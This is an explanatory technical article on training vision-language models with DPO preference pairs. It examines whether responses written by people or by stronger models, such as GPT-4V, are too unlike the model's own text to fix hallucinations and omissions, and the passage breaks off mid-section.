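# Preference data written by people or stronger models, and why vision-language models trained on it can miss image details

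## How a vision-language model learns from preference pairs

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. The models often hallucinate, which here means stating something the image contradicts or does not support. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people check responses to image prompts and found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of those from GPT-4V, the most advanced model of the time. Models have changed a great deal since, but *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey updated through 2026, still lists hallucination as an open problem.

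A common remedy is further training on pairs of responses to the same image, with one response marked as better. In much of this data, a person or a stronger model wrote or corrected at least one response in each pair. That text can differ from what the model in training would write about the image in wording, content or the kinds of error it contains. Several research groups blame this gap, called distributional mismatch, for weak learning, hallucinations that persist after training, and failures to mention visible details. Their argument depends on how the model uses probabilities to produce text.

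### Model structure and the probability of a response

Much of the research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model based on the design in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). The model has three parts. An image encoder, the pretrained network CLIP, turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A connector converts each of these into a vector the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model, Vicuna, then processes the image vectors and the words of the prompt as one sequence and writes the answer. The connector in the first LLaVA was a single trained matrix. According to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network instead, with a CLIP encoder for images of 336 by 336 pixels.

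Liu and colleagues kept the encoder frozen throughout. They trained the connector alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers. Text-only GPT models had written those answers from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images. According to Li and colleagues, the strongest commercial model families of 2025 and 2026 are instead single networks trained on text and images from the start. Most of them still produce text one piece at a time, so what follows applies to them too.

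Those pieces are tokens, words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms and add:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x, m) = \sum_{i} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, m, y_{<i})$$

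Here *m* is the image, *x* the prompt, *y* the response, and *y*<sub>&lt;i</sub> the part of the response before token *i*. The letter π stands for the model, which papers in this area also call the policy.

For example, if a caption has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the caption's total log-probability is about −22.3, or a probability of two in ten billion. Any particular long caption is improbable, even one the model might well write. If an editor replaces one token with a word to which the model gives a probability of 0.001, the total drops to about −29.0, because that word lowers the total as much as about 30 of the other tokens combined.

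### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of an image, a prompt, a preferred response *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected response *y*<sub>l</sub>. The older method first trains a separate reward model to give each response a score *r*. This training usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers *y*<sub>w</sub> is σ(*r*<sub>w</sub> − *r*<sub>l</sub>). The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give a probability of one half.

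Training then looks for a model whose responses score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The starting point is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage. In the notation of Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y, m)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, m) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, m)\big]$$

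where π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> the reference model, and β sets the price of drift. The drift itself is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Suppose only two responses are possible. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37; it would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities. Each logarithm is weighted by the trained model's probability, so a response that the trained model writes often and the reference model rarely writes adds a lot to the divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text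 on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The same paper showed how to do without the reward model. For any reward there is an exact formula for the model that best meets the objective, and Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward:

$$r(x, y, m) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, m)} + \beta \log Z(x, m)$$

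The quantity *Z* is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends only on the image and the prompt. Both responses in a pair share these, so *Z* cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the loss that gives direct preference optimization (DPO) its name:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x, m)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x, m)}\right)\right]$$

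The first logarithm is positive if training has made the preferred response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable. The second does the same for the rejected response. The function σ turns the difference into the probability of ranking the pair correctly, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small. When training starts, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ gives 0.5, and every pair has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The KL penalty, no longer a separate term, enters implicitly through the reference model in the denominators, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

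β decides how far the model must move before a pair counts as learned. For σ to reach 0.9, the bracket must reach ln 9, about 2.2. With β at 0.1 the two log-ratios must then lie 22 units apart; with β at 0.5, a gap of 4.4 is enough. A high β therefore holds the model closer to its starting point.

This loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it can fall because the preferred response gains probability or because the rejected one loses it. It also doesn't check either response against the image. The image affects the loss only through the probabilities the model assigns to the responses, and the judgement about which description is more accurate comes entirely from the pair's label.

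Online reinforcement learning pursues the same objective as direct preference optimization (DPO), but the model generates its own responses during training. A reward model scores these responses, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the model toward those with higher scores. DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs, regardless of who or what wrote them, and doesn't sample new responses during training.

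### On-policy and off-policy responses

In reinforcement learning, data are on-policy if they come from the current policy, and they become off-policy once an update changes it. Yang and colleagues loosen this definition for DPO, arguing that fine-tuning changes a language model's sampling probabilities only a little. They call a response on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold ε, and off-policy if that probability is low or close to zero. A response written by a person or another model can therefore be on-policy, if the model being trained was already likely to produce it when training began.

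The threshold is only a rough guide. A fixed ε on the probability of a whole response would classify almost any long caption as off-policy, including the 100-token caption above, even though the model assigns a high probability to each of its tokens. Using the average log-probability per token avoids this problem and shows that being on-policy is a matter of degree.

Online training stays close to on-policy because the model supplies the text and the KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Nothing in DPO enforces this. In the standard recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sample responses from the reference model and people then compare them. But they recognised that developers would rather reuse public data sets. When the model that produced the data is unavailable, they recommend first training on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference model, to reduce the mismatch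 between the reference model and the distribution the data came from. Their experiments covered only text.

### Two ways to overlook an image

Researchers often write that a model "overlooks" or "ignores" the image, but they don't always mean the same thing. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, mean that the model answers from what it has learned about language instead of from the picture. Older models had this fault too. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, describe a captioning system that added "and a fork" to its description of a plate of food with broccoli, though there was no fork. A model given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while a model given only the preceding words predicted a fork. Across the systems they tested, those that hallucinated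 more also tended to make language-based errors of this kind.

The other meaning is omission, where the response leaves out a detail that is visible in the image and relevant to the prompt. Rohrbach and colleagues treat this as a separate and less clear-cut failure, since a caption is a summary and isn't expected to list everything. They cite research showing that visually impaired people differ in whether they prefer coverage or correctness. A response can have one fault without the other. It may describe two objects accurately and omit the rest, or name everything in the room and add a fork that isn't there because of a learned association.

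Some researchers call both errors hallucination, which makes this harder to follow. In *Two Causes, Not One*, Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) call them "omission hallucination" and "fabrication hallucination" and argue that they have different causes. In their main example, an image shows a person holding a spoon. The model answers "no" when asked whether there is a spoon, although the attention heads that usually locate objects point to the right spot. They conclude that the model had captured the spoon but with too little confidence to say so. That is plausible, but attention to a region does not prove that the model had identified the object there. Their test of a known decoding method is better evidence for counting the errors separately. The method contrasts the model's outputs for an intact and a distorted image. On yes/no questions about photographs, it reduced omissions by LLaVA-1.5-7B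 (the seven-billion-parameter version) but increased fabrications.

### Measuring hallucination and coverage

The most common measure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It relies on COCO, a public collection of photographs with outlines and labels for 80 kinds of object. A program finds the object words in a caption, maps synonyms to the COCO labels ("player" becomes "person"), and counts each object as present if the image's labels or human-written captions include it. Both sources are necessary because people leave objects out of captions, and the label "dining table" does not cover everything people call a table.

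The object-level score, CHAIRi, is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image. The caption-level score, CHAIRs, is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. The *s* stands for "sentence", which suited the short captions of 2018, but recent work such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) scores entire detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, which leave more room for error. Rohrbach and colleagues' systems had CHAIRs scores between 7.4% and 17.7% on the standard test images, while Zhou and colleagues report 48.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. These results should not be compared directly.

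Neither score measures what a caption leaves out, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds recall, the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions. Recall is also called coverage.

Suppose an image has eight annotated objects: a person, a dog, a bicycle, a bench, a backpack, a car, a traffic light and a bottle. A caption names the first four and a frisbee, which is not in the image. One of the five named objects is absent, so the caption's hallucination score, CHAIRi, is 1/5. The caption names four of the eight annotated objects, so its coverage is 4/8. If the caption names only the person and the dog, CHAIRi falls to zero, a perfect score, but coverage halves to 2/8. A combined score, F1, which is the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of named objects that are present, falls from 0.62 to 0.40.

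Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, found the same trade-off in real output. When they cut models' responses off at different lengths, longer responses had both higher coverage and a higher risk of hallucination. Their benchmark, AMBER, has 1,004 images annotated for 337 kinds of object, including background such as floors and carpets. It reports an object-level CHAIR score, coverage ("Cover") and the share of responses with any hallucination ("Hal"), each averaged over the images. The program that extracts the objects also makes mistakes. For example, it may take the colour orange for a fruit, or count the "water" in "water bottle" as an invented object.

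Yu and colleagues use a version of Object HalBench that again relies on the COCO labels and requests a detailed description with eight different prompts. It reports response-level and mention-level hallucination rates, which are similar to CHAIRs and CHAIRi, but does not report coverage.

CHAIRi counts an object again each time the caption mentions it, as Lee (2026) points out in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*. If the caption above mentioned the dog five more times, its CHAIRi would drop from 1/5 to 1/10, even though the frisbee would still be there. Lee found that 57% to 65% of object mentions were repeats in captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B and four further-trained versions of it. When each object was counted once per caption, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate was 26.4%, compared with a CHAIRi of 14.4%.

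| Measure | What it divides | LLaVA-1.5 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIRi | mentions of absent objects by all object mentions | 14.9% | Zhou and colleagues |
| CHAIRs | captions with an absent object by all captions | 48.8% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Recall on COCO | annotated objects named by all annotated objects | 80.5% | Lee |
| AMBER CHAIR | absent objects named by all objects named | 7.8% | Wang and colleagues |
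| AMBER Cover | annotated objects named by all annotated objects | 51.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| AMBER Hal | responses with an absent object by all responses | 36.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| Object HalBench, response level | responses with an absent object by all responses | 46.3% | Yu and colleagues |
| Object HalBench, mention level | mentions of absent objects by all object mentions | 22.6% | Yu and colleagues |

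The same model names 80.5% of the annotated objects on one benchmark and 51.0% on the other, so a coverage figure means little without the list of objects behind it. All of these measures also cover only objects. AMBER tests attributes and relations only through yes/no questions, so a description can omit the colour of a dog or the number of cars without lowering its coverage score. Many model errors involve such details. When Yu and colleagues had annotators correct hallucinations in model responses, 41.2% of the corrections concerned objects, and the rest concerned positions, numbers, attributes, actions and other details.

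## How outside preference data differ from what the model would write

The target model (the one being trained) readily produces inaccurate responses for preference pairs, but accurate ones are scarcer. In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) had a vision-language model describe photographs in detail and found that only a small proportion of the descriptions were free of hallucinations. Developers therefore turn to outside preference data, meaning pairs that include text from people or a stronger model. How much this text differs from what the target model would write depends a good deal on which part of the work each person or model did.

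### Who writes and who judges

Making a preference pair involves writing the responses and deciding which is better. Papers on the mismatch often don't distinguish between these two tasks. In *Calibrated Self-Rewarding*, for example, Zhou and colleagues describe external preference data as preferences obtained from human annotators or GPT-4, which could mean that the annotator ranks the target model's responses or rewrites them.

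The judge affects DPO only through the pair's label. If people rank two samples from the target model, the judgement comes from outside but both texts are on-policy. Yang and colleagues describe RLAIF-V as working this way, with a stronger model as the judge. A bad judge can still do damage, for example by favouring long responses regardless of accuracy. But fixing such labelling errors requires a different method from fixing pairs that contain responses the target model would hardly ever write.

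### Errors inserted into a reference answer

A preference pair can be built from an existing answer, as in POVID, the method Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) present in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They wanted to avoid pairs in which both responses are wrong, because such pairs give a model little help in matching the image to the right description. So they took 17,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, the data LLaVA's developers used for fine-tuning, and kept each existing answer as the preferred response. GPT-4V then wrote the rejected response by adding plausible errors. In captions, it could add an object that often appears with those in the picture, change how objects relate to each other, or change an attribute such as a colour. In reasoning questions, it changed the reasoning, and also the final answer where the new reasoning required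 it.

One of their pairs describes two men in a small boat. In the preferred response, one man stands near the centre while the other rows, and the man in a headscarf watches a television on the boat. In the rejected response, written by GPT-4V, the men have fishing poles, the standing man is sitting, and both men watch the television. Most of the other wording is the same, but the headscarf is missing, so the rejected response contains an omission as well as several false statements.

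Nobody judges such a pair. Its label follows from the way GPT-4V made the pair, and the label is only as good as the reference answer. The POVID paper calls these answers "groundtruth", which overstates their accuracy. GPT models wrote them without access to the images, and Yu and colleagues point out that this practice inevitably introduces hallucinations.

Yang and colleagues count a reference answer as on-policy if the target model's earlier fine-tuning included it. By that standard, POVID's mismatch is mainly in its rejected responses. This standard is loose, because fine-tuning on an answer raises its probability but may not make it high. They group HALVA, a method by Sarkar and colleagues, with POVID because it also trains the model to prefer a reference answer over a version with inserted hallucinations.

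POVID's second stage draws errors from the target model itself. It adds noise to the image and, at each position, takes the model's most probable next token given the preceding words of the preferred answer. In the paper's illustration, the text so far mentions a knife and the correct next word is "plate". With moderate noise, "fork" becomes more probable than "plate". With too much noise, the most probable word is "pixel", because the noise has become the most prominent thing in the image.

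### Corrections of the model's own response

Another way to create preference data is to have someone correct a model's description of an image. For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues collected responses to 1,400 prompts from Muffin, an open vision-language model. Annotators corrected only the wrong segments. The corrected responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, so most of Muffin's text remained.

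As a hypothetical example of a preference pair, suppose a model is given a photograph of a park with a person, a dog, a bicycle, a bench, a backpack and a distant traffic light, and writes, "A dog jumps for a frisbee beside a person on a bench. A bicycle leans against the bench." The photograph has no frisbee, so an annotator following the RLHF-V procedure would change the first sentence to "A dog stands beside a person on a bench" and leave the second unchanged.

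Yu and colleagues preferred this to ranking because annotators often can't agree on which of two long responses is better when each has merits and flaws, and because a ranking doesn't supply the right answer when both responses are wrong. If two descriptions misread a clock, choosing the better one still doesn't tell the model what time the clock shows.

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 to correct the target model's descriptions in a method called HA-DPO (hallucination-aware DPO). The model described images from Visual Genome, a data set whose images each have many marked regions with written descriptions. GPT-4 received the model's description and all of these annotations, looked for contradictions and wrote a corrected version. For the park scene it might return: "In the image, a dog stands attentively next to a person seated on a park bench, with a backpack resting nearby. A bicycle leans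 against the bench, and a traffic light appears in the distance." This version leaves out the frisbee, but it also changes most of the original phrasing and adds two objects that the model never mentioned.

To deal with the change of style, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite both responses in each pair, keeping the accurate one accurate and the false one false. With three rounds of rewriting, 2,000 images yielded 6,000 accurate responses. Both responses in a pair then read like GPT-4, so they no longer differ in style. But the rewrite also replaces the rejected response, which the target model had written, with GPT-4's text. HA-DPO therefore narrows the gap between the two responses but probably moves the pair further from what the target model would write.

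Yang and colleagues group HSA-DPO with RLHF-V and HA-DPO as methods in which a person or an AI system finds and corrects the errors in a model's response. Within this group, I think how much the corrected response differs from what the model would write depends more on whether the corrector is told to change as little as possible than on whether the corrector is human.

Researchers can ask either GPT-4V or a person to make a careful, minimal edit to a caption, and a person who is free to change anything can rewrite the caption completely.

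### Responses from other models

Some data sets collect whole responses from many models instead of editing responses. VLFeedback, which Li and colleagues built in 2023 to train the model Silkie, contains responses from 12 vision-language models. GPT-4V rated each response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations. A pair for the park scene might rank "A dog and its owner rest by a bench where someone has left a bicycle" above "The image features a man playing frisbee with his dog. Several people are watching." Neither response is an edit of the other, so they differ in wording, length, order and content.

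When a preference dataset pools responses from 12 models, the target model contributes little, even if it is one of the 12. If all 12 contribute equally and each pair combines responses from two different models chosen at random, 55 of the 66 possible combinations leave out the target model, so five in six pairs contain nothing it wrote.

LLaVA-RLHF, also from 2023, used human preferences, 10,000 of them according to Yu and colleagues. According to *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), a survey, these preferences were used to train a reward model, and LLaVA-RLHF was then trained on its own responses through reinforcement learning with PPO. The human judgements therefore influenced LLaVA-RLHF through the reward model's scores, regardless of who had written the ranked responses. For a comparison in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding*, Zhou and colleagues used the same preferences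 for a round of preference learning on LLaVA-1.5, which was therefore trained on the ranked responses themselves, although it had not written them.

| Method | Preferred response | Rejected response | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID, first stage | Reference answer from LLaVA's fine-tuning data | GPT-4V's edit of the reference answer | None |
| POVID, second stage | The same reference answer | Adds the target model's output for a noised image | None |
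| RLHF-V | A person's correction | Muffin's response | The person correcting it |
| HA-DPO | GPT-4's correction, reworded by GPT-4 | The target model's response, reworded by GPT-4 | GPT-4 with Visual Genome annotations |
| VLFeedback | One of 12 models | Another of the 12 models | GPT-4V |
| RLAIF-V | The target model | The target model | A stronger model |

Most of these methods date from 2023 and 2024, when GPT-4V was the obvious outside expert. Yet *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that 29.0% of GPT-4V's captions mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the image, compared with 51.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's. The paper's own method, AVES-DPO, uses only open models in its checking stage.

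### What the mismatch consists of

The most visible part is wording. Yu and colleagues write the difference between the two responses in a pair as a sum:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

Here *Y*<sub>p</sub> is the behaviour people prefer, such as accuracy. *Y*<sub>s</sub> is shallow bias, a feature that tends to accompany preferred responses but isn't why people prefer them. *Y*<sub>n</sub> is ordinary variation in wording that doesn't change the meaning. If GPT-4 opens every correction with "In the image", that phrase belongs to *Y*<sub>s</sub>, and a model can lower its loss by learning the phrase. If preferred responses vary between "seated" and "sitting" with no pattern, the difference belongs to *Y*<sub>n</sub>. This variation doesn't mislead the model, but it obscures the useful signal, so training needs more pairs.

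Outside responses also differ in length from the model's own. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens removes most of the penalty on longer responses, but it doesn't account for the extra content they usually contain.

That content can include things the annotator can see and the target model cannot. A person may look at the photograph at full size, and GPT-4 in HA-DPO works from written annotations. LLaVA-1.5's encoder divides its 336-pixel-wide image into squares 14 pixels wide. When a photograph 640 pixels wide is shrunk to 336, a bottle 20 pixels wide becomes about 10 pixels wide, narrower than one square. An annotator can confidently write "bottle" when the target model has very little evidence for it.

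The text of a correction isn't enough to tell whether the encoder lost the missing detail. If the model gives "bottle" a low probability, the encoder may have lost the bottle, or the image features may contain it but the language model rarely mentions bottles in park scenes. The spoon that the model denied in Si and colleagues' example could be a case where the features contained the object. The pair trains the model to produce a word it has no visual basis for only when the encoder has lost the object.

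The rejected response can also differ from what the target model would write, if it contains errors that the model would not make. Fishing poles are a plausible hallucination in a boat, but GPT-4V chose them by guessing what a model would hallucinate. Yang and colleagues object that training on such pairs raises the probability of the reference answer without identifying the model's real errors, and leaves those errors largely uncorrected.

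Even two sizes of the same model make different errors. In the material Lim and colleagues gathered for training, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an object hallucination rate of 37.9%, compared with 34.3% for the 13-billion-parameter version. But the larger model did worse on attributes and relationships, with rates of 20.5% and 41.9% respectively. Rejected responses that suit one model may therefore suit the other less well. RLHF-V's data may also be less suitable for training LLaVA-1.5, because they contain Muffin's mistakes.

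*Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) makes a direct comparison, using a method that contrasts accurate captions with hallucinated ones. For both objects and actions, results were better when the hallucinated captions were built around errors the target model was prone to than when a GPT-4 model wrote them using HALVA's strategy. This is good evidence that the origin of the errors matters, but the method is not DPO, so the size of the effect may not carry over to DPO.

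### Early measurements with likelihoods

If outside text differs from what the target model would write, the difference should show up in the probabilities the model assigns to it. Zhao and colleagues plotted log-likelihoods for the hallucinated descriptions and for GPT-4's corrections, and the distributions were clearly separated. They attributed the gap to style rather than hallucination. After GPT-4 reworded both sides, the distributions came together, even though one response in each pair was still false. This supports their explanation, since a gap caused by falsehood should have survived the rewording. It is not conclusive, because a rewrite can also add or drop details.

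In an appendix to *Calibrated Self-Rewarding*, Zhou and colleagues tested rejected responses written by GPT-4V. They took 500 samples from LLaVA-1.5-7B and used their method's scores to choose a preferred and a rejected response for each from the model's own output. They then had GPT-4V turn the preferred responses into additional rejected ones. They instructed it to keep the original format and order as far as possible, to add or alter objects so that they were wrong but related to the image, and to make the result hard to detect.

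LLaVA-1.5-7B's probabilities still separated the preferred responses more clearly from GPT-4V's versions than from the model's own rejected responses. GPT-4V had started from the model's text and had been told to disguise its changes, so even a light outside edit seems to leave a detectable difference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model learns less from such pairs, and say that the result "partially supports" this. They are right to be cautious, since they show the result only as a plot, and the model's own rejected responses were bound to get high probabilities because the model had generated them. The plot also doesn't measure learning, because every pair starts DPO with the same loss.

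### The likelihood margin

Lim and colleagues measured the preferred side. Their quantity, here called the likelihood margin, is the average log-probability per token of a corrected response minus that of the original:

$$M = \frac{1}{L_c}\sum_{i=1}^{L_c} \log \pi(y^c_i \mid x, m, y^c_{<i}) \;-\; \frac{1}{L_o}\sum_{i=1}^{L_o} \log \pi(y^o_i \mid x, m, y^o_{<i})$$

The corrected response *y*<sup>c</sup> has *L*<sub>c</sub> tokens, the original *y*<sup>o</sup> has *L*<sub>o</sub>, and π is the target model. A margin of zero means the model assigns both texts the same probability per token, and a negative margin means it assigns the correction a lower one.

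For example, the earlier hypothetical caption of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has an average log-probability of ln 0.8, or about −0.22.

| Response | Token probabilities | Average log-probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original caption | 100 tokens at 0.8 | −0.22 | |
| Self-correction | 90 tokens at 0.79 | −0.24 | −0.01 |
| Same facts, new wording | 100 tokens at 0.61 | −0.49 | −0.27 |
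| Same wording, four new content words | 96 tokens at 0.8, 4 at 0.001 | −0.49 | −0.27 |
| One corrected word | 99 tokens at 0.8, 1 at 0.001 | −0.29 | −0.07 |

For their pilot study, Lim and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe COCO images in detail and kept 200 captions in which their checking system had found hallucinations. They then obtained two corrected versions of each caption. GPT-4V wrote the first by removing the hallucinations and then enriching the description. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote the second in the same way, using the checking system's list of errors. For this second version, outside models did the judging and the target model did the writing.

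GPT-4V's corrections had clearly negative margins, while the margins of the self-corrections centred near zero. Lim and colleagues plot the two distributions but don't state averages, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size. The near-zero result is still informative because LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote its corrections with the errors listed in the prompt, and the same text could have been improbable without that list.

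The comparison favours self-correction in one respect, because LLaVA-1.5-7B was prompted to fix only the listed items and then, when adding details, to keep the original sentence structure as far as possible. A correction that copies most of the original will have a margin near zero almost whatever it changes. In the last row of the table, for example, the corrected word is all there is to learn from the pair and has a probability of one in a thousand, yet the margin is only −0.07.

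The comparison also favors the original caption. LLaVA-1.5-7B generated it, so it is probable by construction, and most other descriptions of the image would score lower. A second caption sampled from the same model would be a fairer baseline, because it would show how far the margin falls without outside edits. All 200 original captions also contained hallucinations that were probable enough for the model to generate. A correction has to replace them, so part of a negative margin may reflect what the model needs to learn.

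Lim and colleagues' data can't establish that GPT-4V's negative margins reflect the "distinct stylistic patterns" they infer, because GPT-4V changed the wording and added visual details in the same correction. The third and fourth rows of the table show identical margins for those two changes. Separating their effects would require another set of captions that state GPT-4V's facts in LLaVA-1.5-7B's usual wording.

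## What preference optimization does with responses the model would rarely write

If a correction has a negative likelihood margin, the target model would rarely write it, but training on it may still work. Any disadvantage for improbable text has to arise as training changes the model, which depends on the gradient of the loss.

### The gradient and its weight

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the loss fastest. Each training step moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. For one pair, let *u* be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, which is β times the difference between the two log-ratios. This is the reward margin. It compares how far training has moved the two responses, whereas the likelihood margin compares how probable two texts are under one model. The loss is −log σ(*u*), and its derivative with respect to *u*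 is −σ(−*u*). The reference model never changes, so its terms drop out, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, m)\big]$$

A step against this gradient pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor σ(−*u*) weights the whole pair and equals the probability that the model, used as a judge, would rank the pair wrongly. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when the reward margin reaches 2, and 0.018 when it reaches 4. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs the model still ranks wrongly and almost none to pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin. The weight doesn't depend on either response's absolute probability, so an off-policy pair starts at 0.5 like any other.

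### Can the model learn an improbable response?

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can make almost no use of a preferred response that is strictly off-policy. They begin with the KL penalty, which depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for a response and the reference model's. If the reference model's probability approaches zero while the trained model's stays above zero, that logarithm grows without limit, and so does the penalty. They conclude that a model trained on this objective can "never" learn such a response.

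They then use the gradient to explain why learning stops while the preferred response is still too improbable for the model to produce. A small rise in the response's probability makes its implicit reward large, and the weight goes to zero. For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the average log-probability per token of a 100-token preferred response from −2.0 to −1.6. The total log-probability rises by 40, so if the rejected response's probability hasn't changed, the reward margin is 4 and the weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.018. The typical token's probability has risen only from 0.14 to 0.20, still far below the 0.8 in the earlier example of a caption the model might well write.

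The infinite penalty doesn't arise in a real model. A language model turns its scores for the next token into probabilities with a softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. This gives every token, and so every response, some probability above zero. The response above starts with a total log-probability of −200. If training moves 1% of all probability onto it, the divergence is

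$$0.01\,(\ln 0.01 + 200) + 0.99 \ln 0.99 \approx 1.94 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.19, and the response would need a reward about 19 points above the average to make up for it. Moving 1% onto the caption with 0.8 per token costs only 0.17 nats, which a reward advantage of 1.7 covers. Improbable text is expensive under this objective, but the objective doesn't rule it out.

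The argument has the same problem as the threshold ε when applied to whole responses, because it would imply that the model can't learn to produce nearly all long text, including what it already writes. Developers need the model to use accurate words more often, not to reproduce one particular caption, so the useful test is how far each token's probability can rise before the weight vanishes.

To make a correction as probable per token as the model's own text, training must raise the correction's total log-probability by its length in tokens times the size of the likelihood margin. Multiplying that increase by β gives the reward margin when the two become equally probable per token. The table shows this reward margin for 100-token responses, with β at 0.1, the original caption at 0.8 per token, and the rejected response's log-probability unchanged.

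| Preferred response | Likelihood margin at the start | Reward margin when the gap closes | Weight at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corrected word | −0.07 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Same facts, new wording | −0.27 | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| Every token improbable (−2.0 on average) | −1.78 | 17.8 | 0.00000002 |

Training can close the small gaps before the weight becomes too small to be useful. It will close little of the largest gap, so Yang and colleagues' conclusion holds there for practical purposes. The weight approaches zero sooner when responses are longer, when β is higher, or when the rejected response becomes less likely. Lim and colleagues' plots aren't precise enough to place GPT-4V's corrections in this table with confidence.

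Yang and colleagues also measured how DPO affected such text. They took 200 responses that GPT-4V had heavily revised and found that DPO barely changed their average log-probabilities unless the model had first been fine-tuned on corrected responses, a step their own method adds. This is good evidence that DPO alone didn't make the corrections likely. It fits their explanation less well, because the preferred response can only bring the weight near zero by gaining a lot of probability, 0.4 per token in the example above. If its probability barely changed, then either the rejected responses became less likely and brought the weight near zero, or the training was too gentle to change the model much on any data.

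Their divergence figures suggest that DPO changed the model only slightly. On those 200 responses, DPO alone moved the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 by an average of 0.039 nats per token. Fine-tuning the model to bring the corrections on-policy moved it by 0.276, and DPO then moved the fine-tuned model by only 0.025.

Even without the extra step, the model's hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 34.7% to 22.6%. This run seems to have kept the paper's other loss terms, some of which concern the image, so standard DPO might achieve less. The improvement may have come from the rejected responses, which were the model's own hallucinations. DPO lowers their probability directly, whether or not the corrections become likely.

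Other results for outside pairs disagree too much to be conclusive. On Object HalBench, Yang and colleagues found that HA-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level hallucination rate only from 55.7% to 54.0%. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) reports a fall from 51.3% to 39.0% for the same method.

### Learning the style instead of the correction

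A pair can also reach a large reward margin before the model has learned anything from the picture, because of the shallow bias that Yu and colleagues describe. A stock phrase doesn't give a pair a larger margin at the start of training, but it is repeated across many pairs. If GPT-4 opens most of its corrections with "In the image", repeated updates push the model toward that phrase. The factual corrections differ from photograph to photograph, such as a frisbee in one and a bottle in the next, so their effects add up more slowly.

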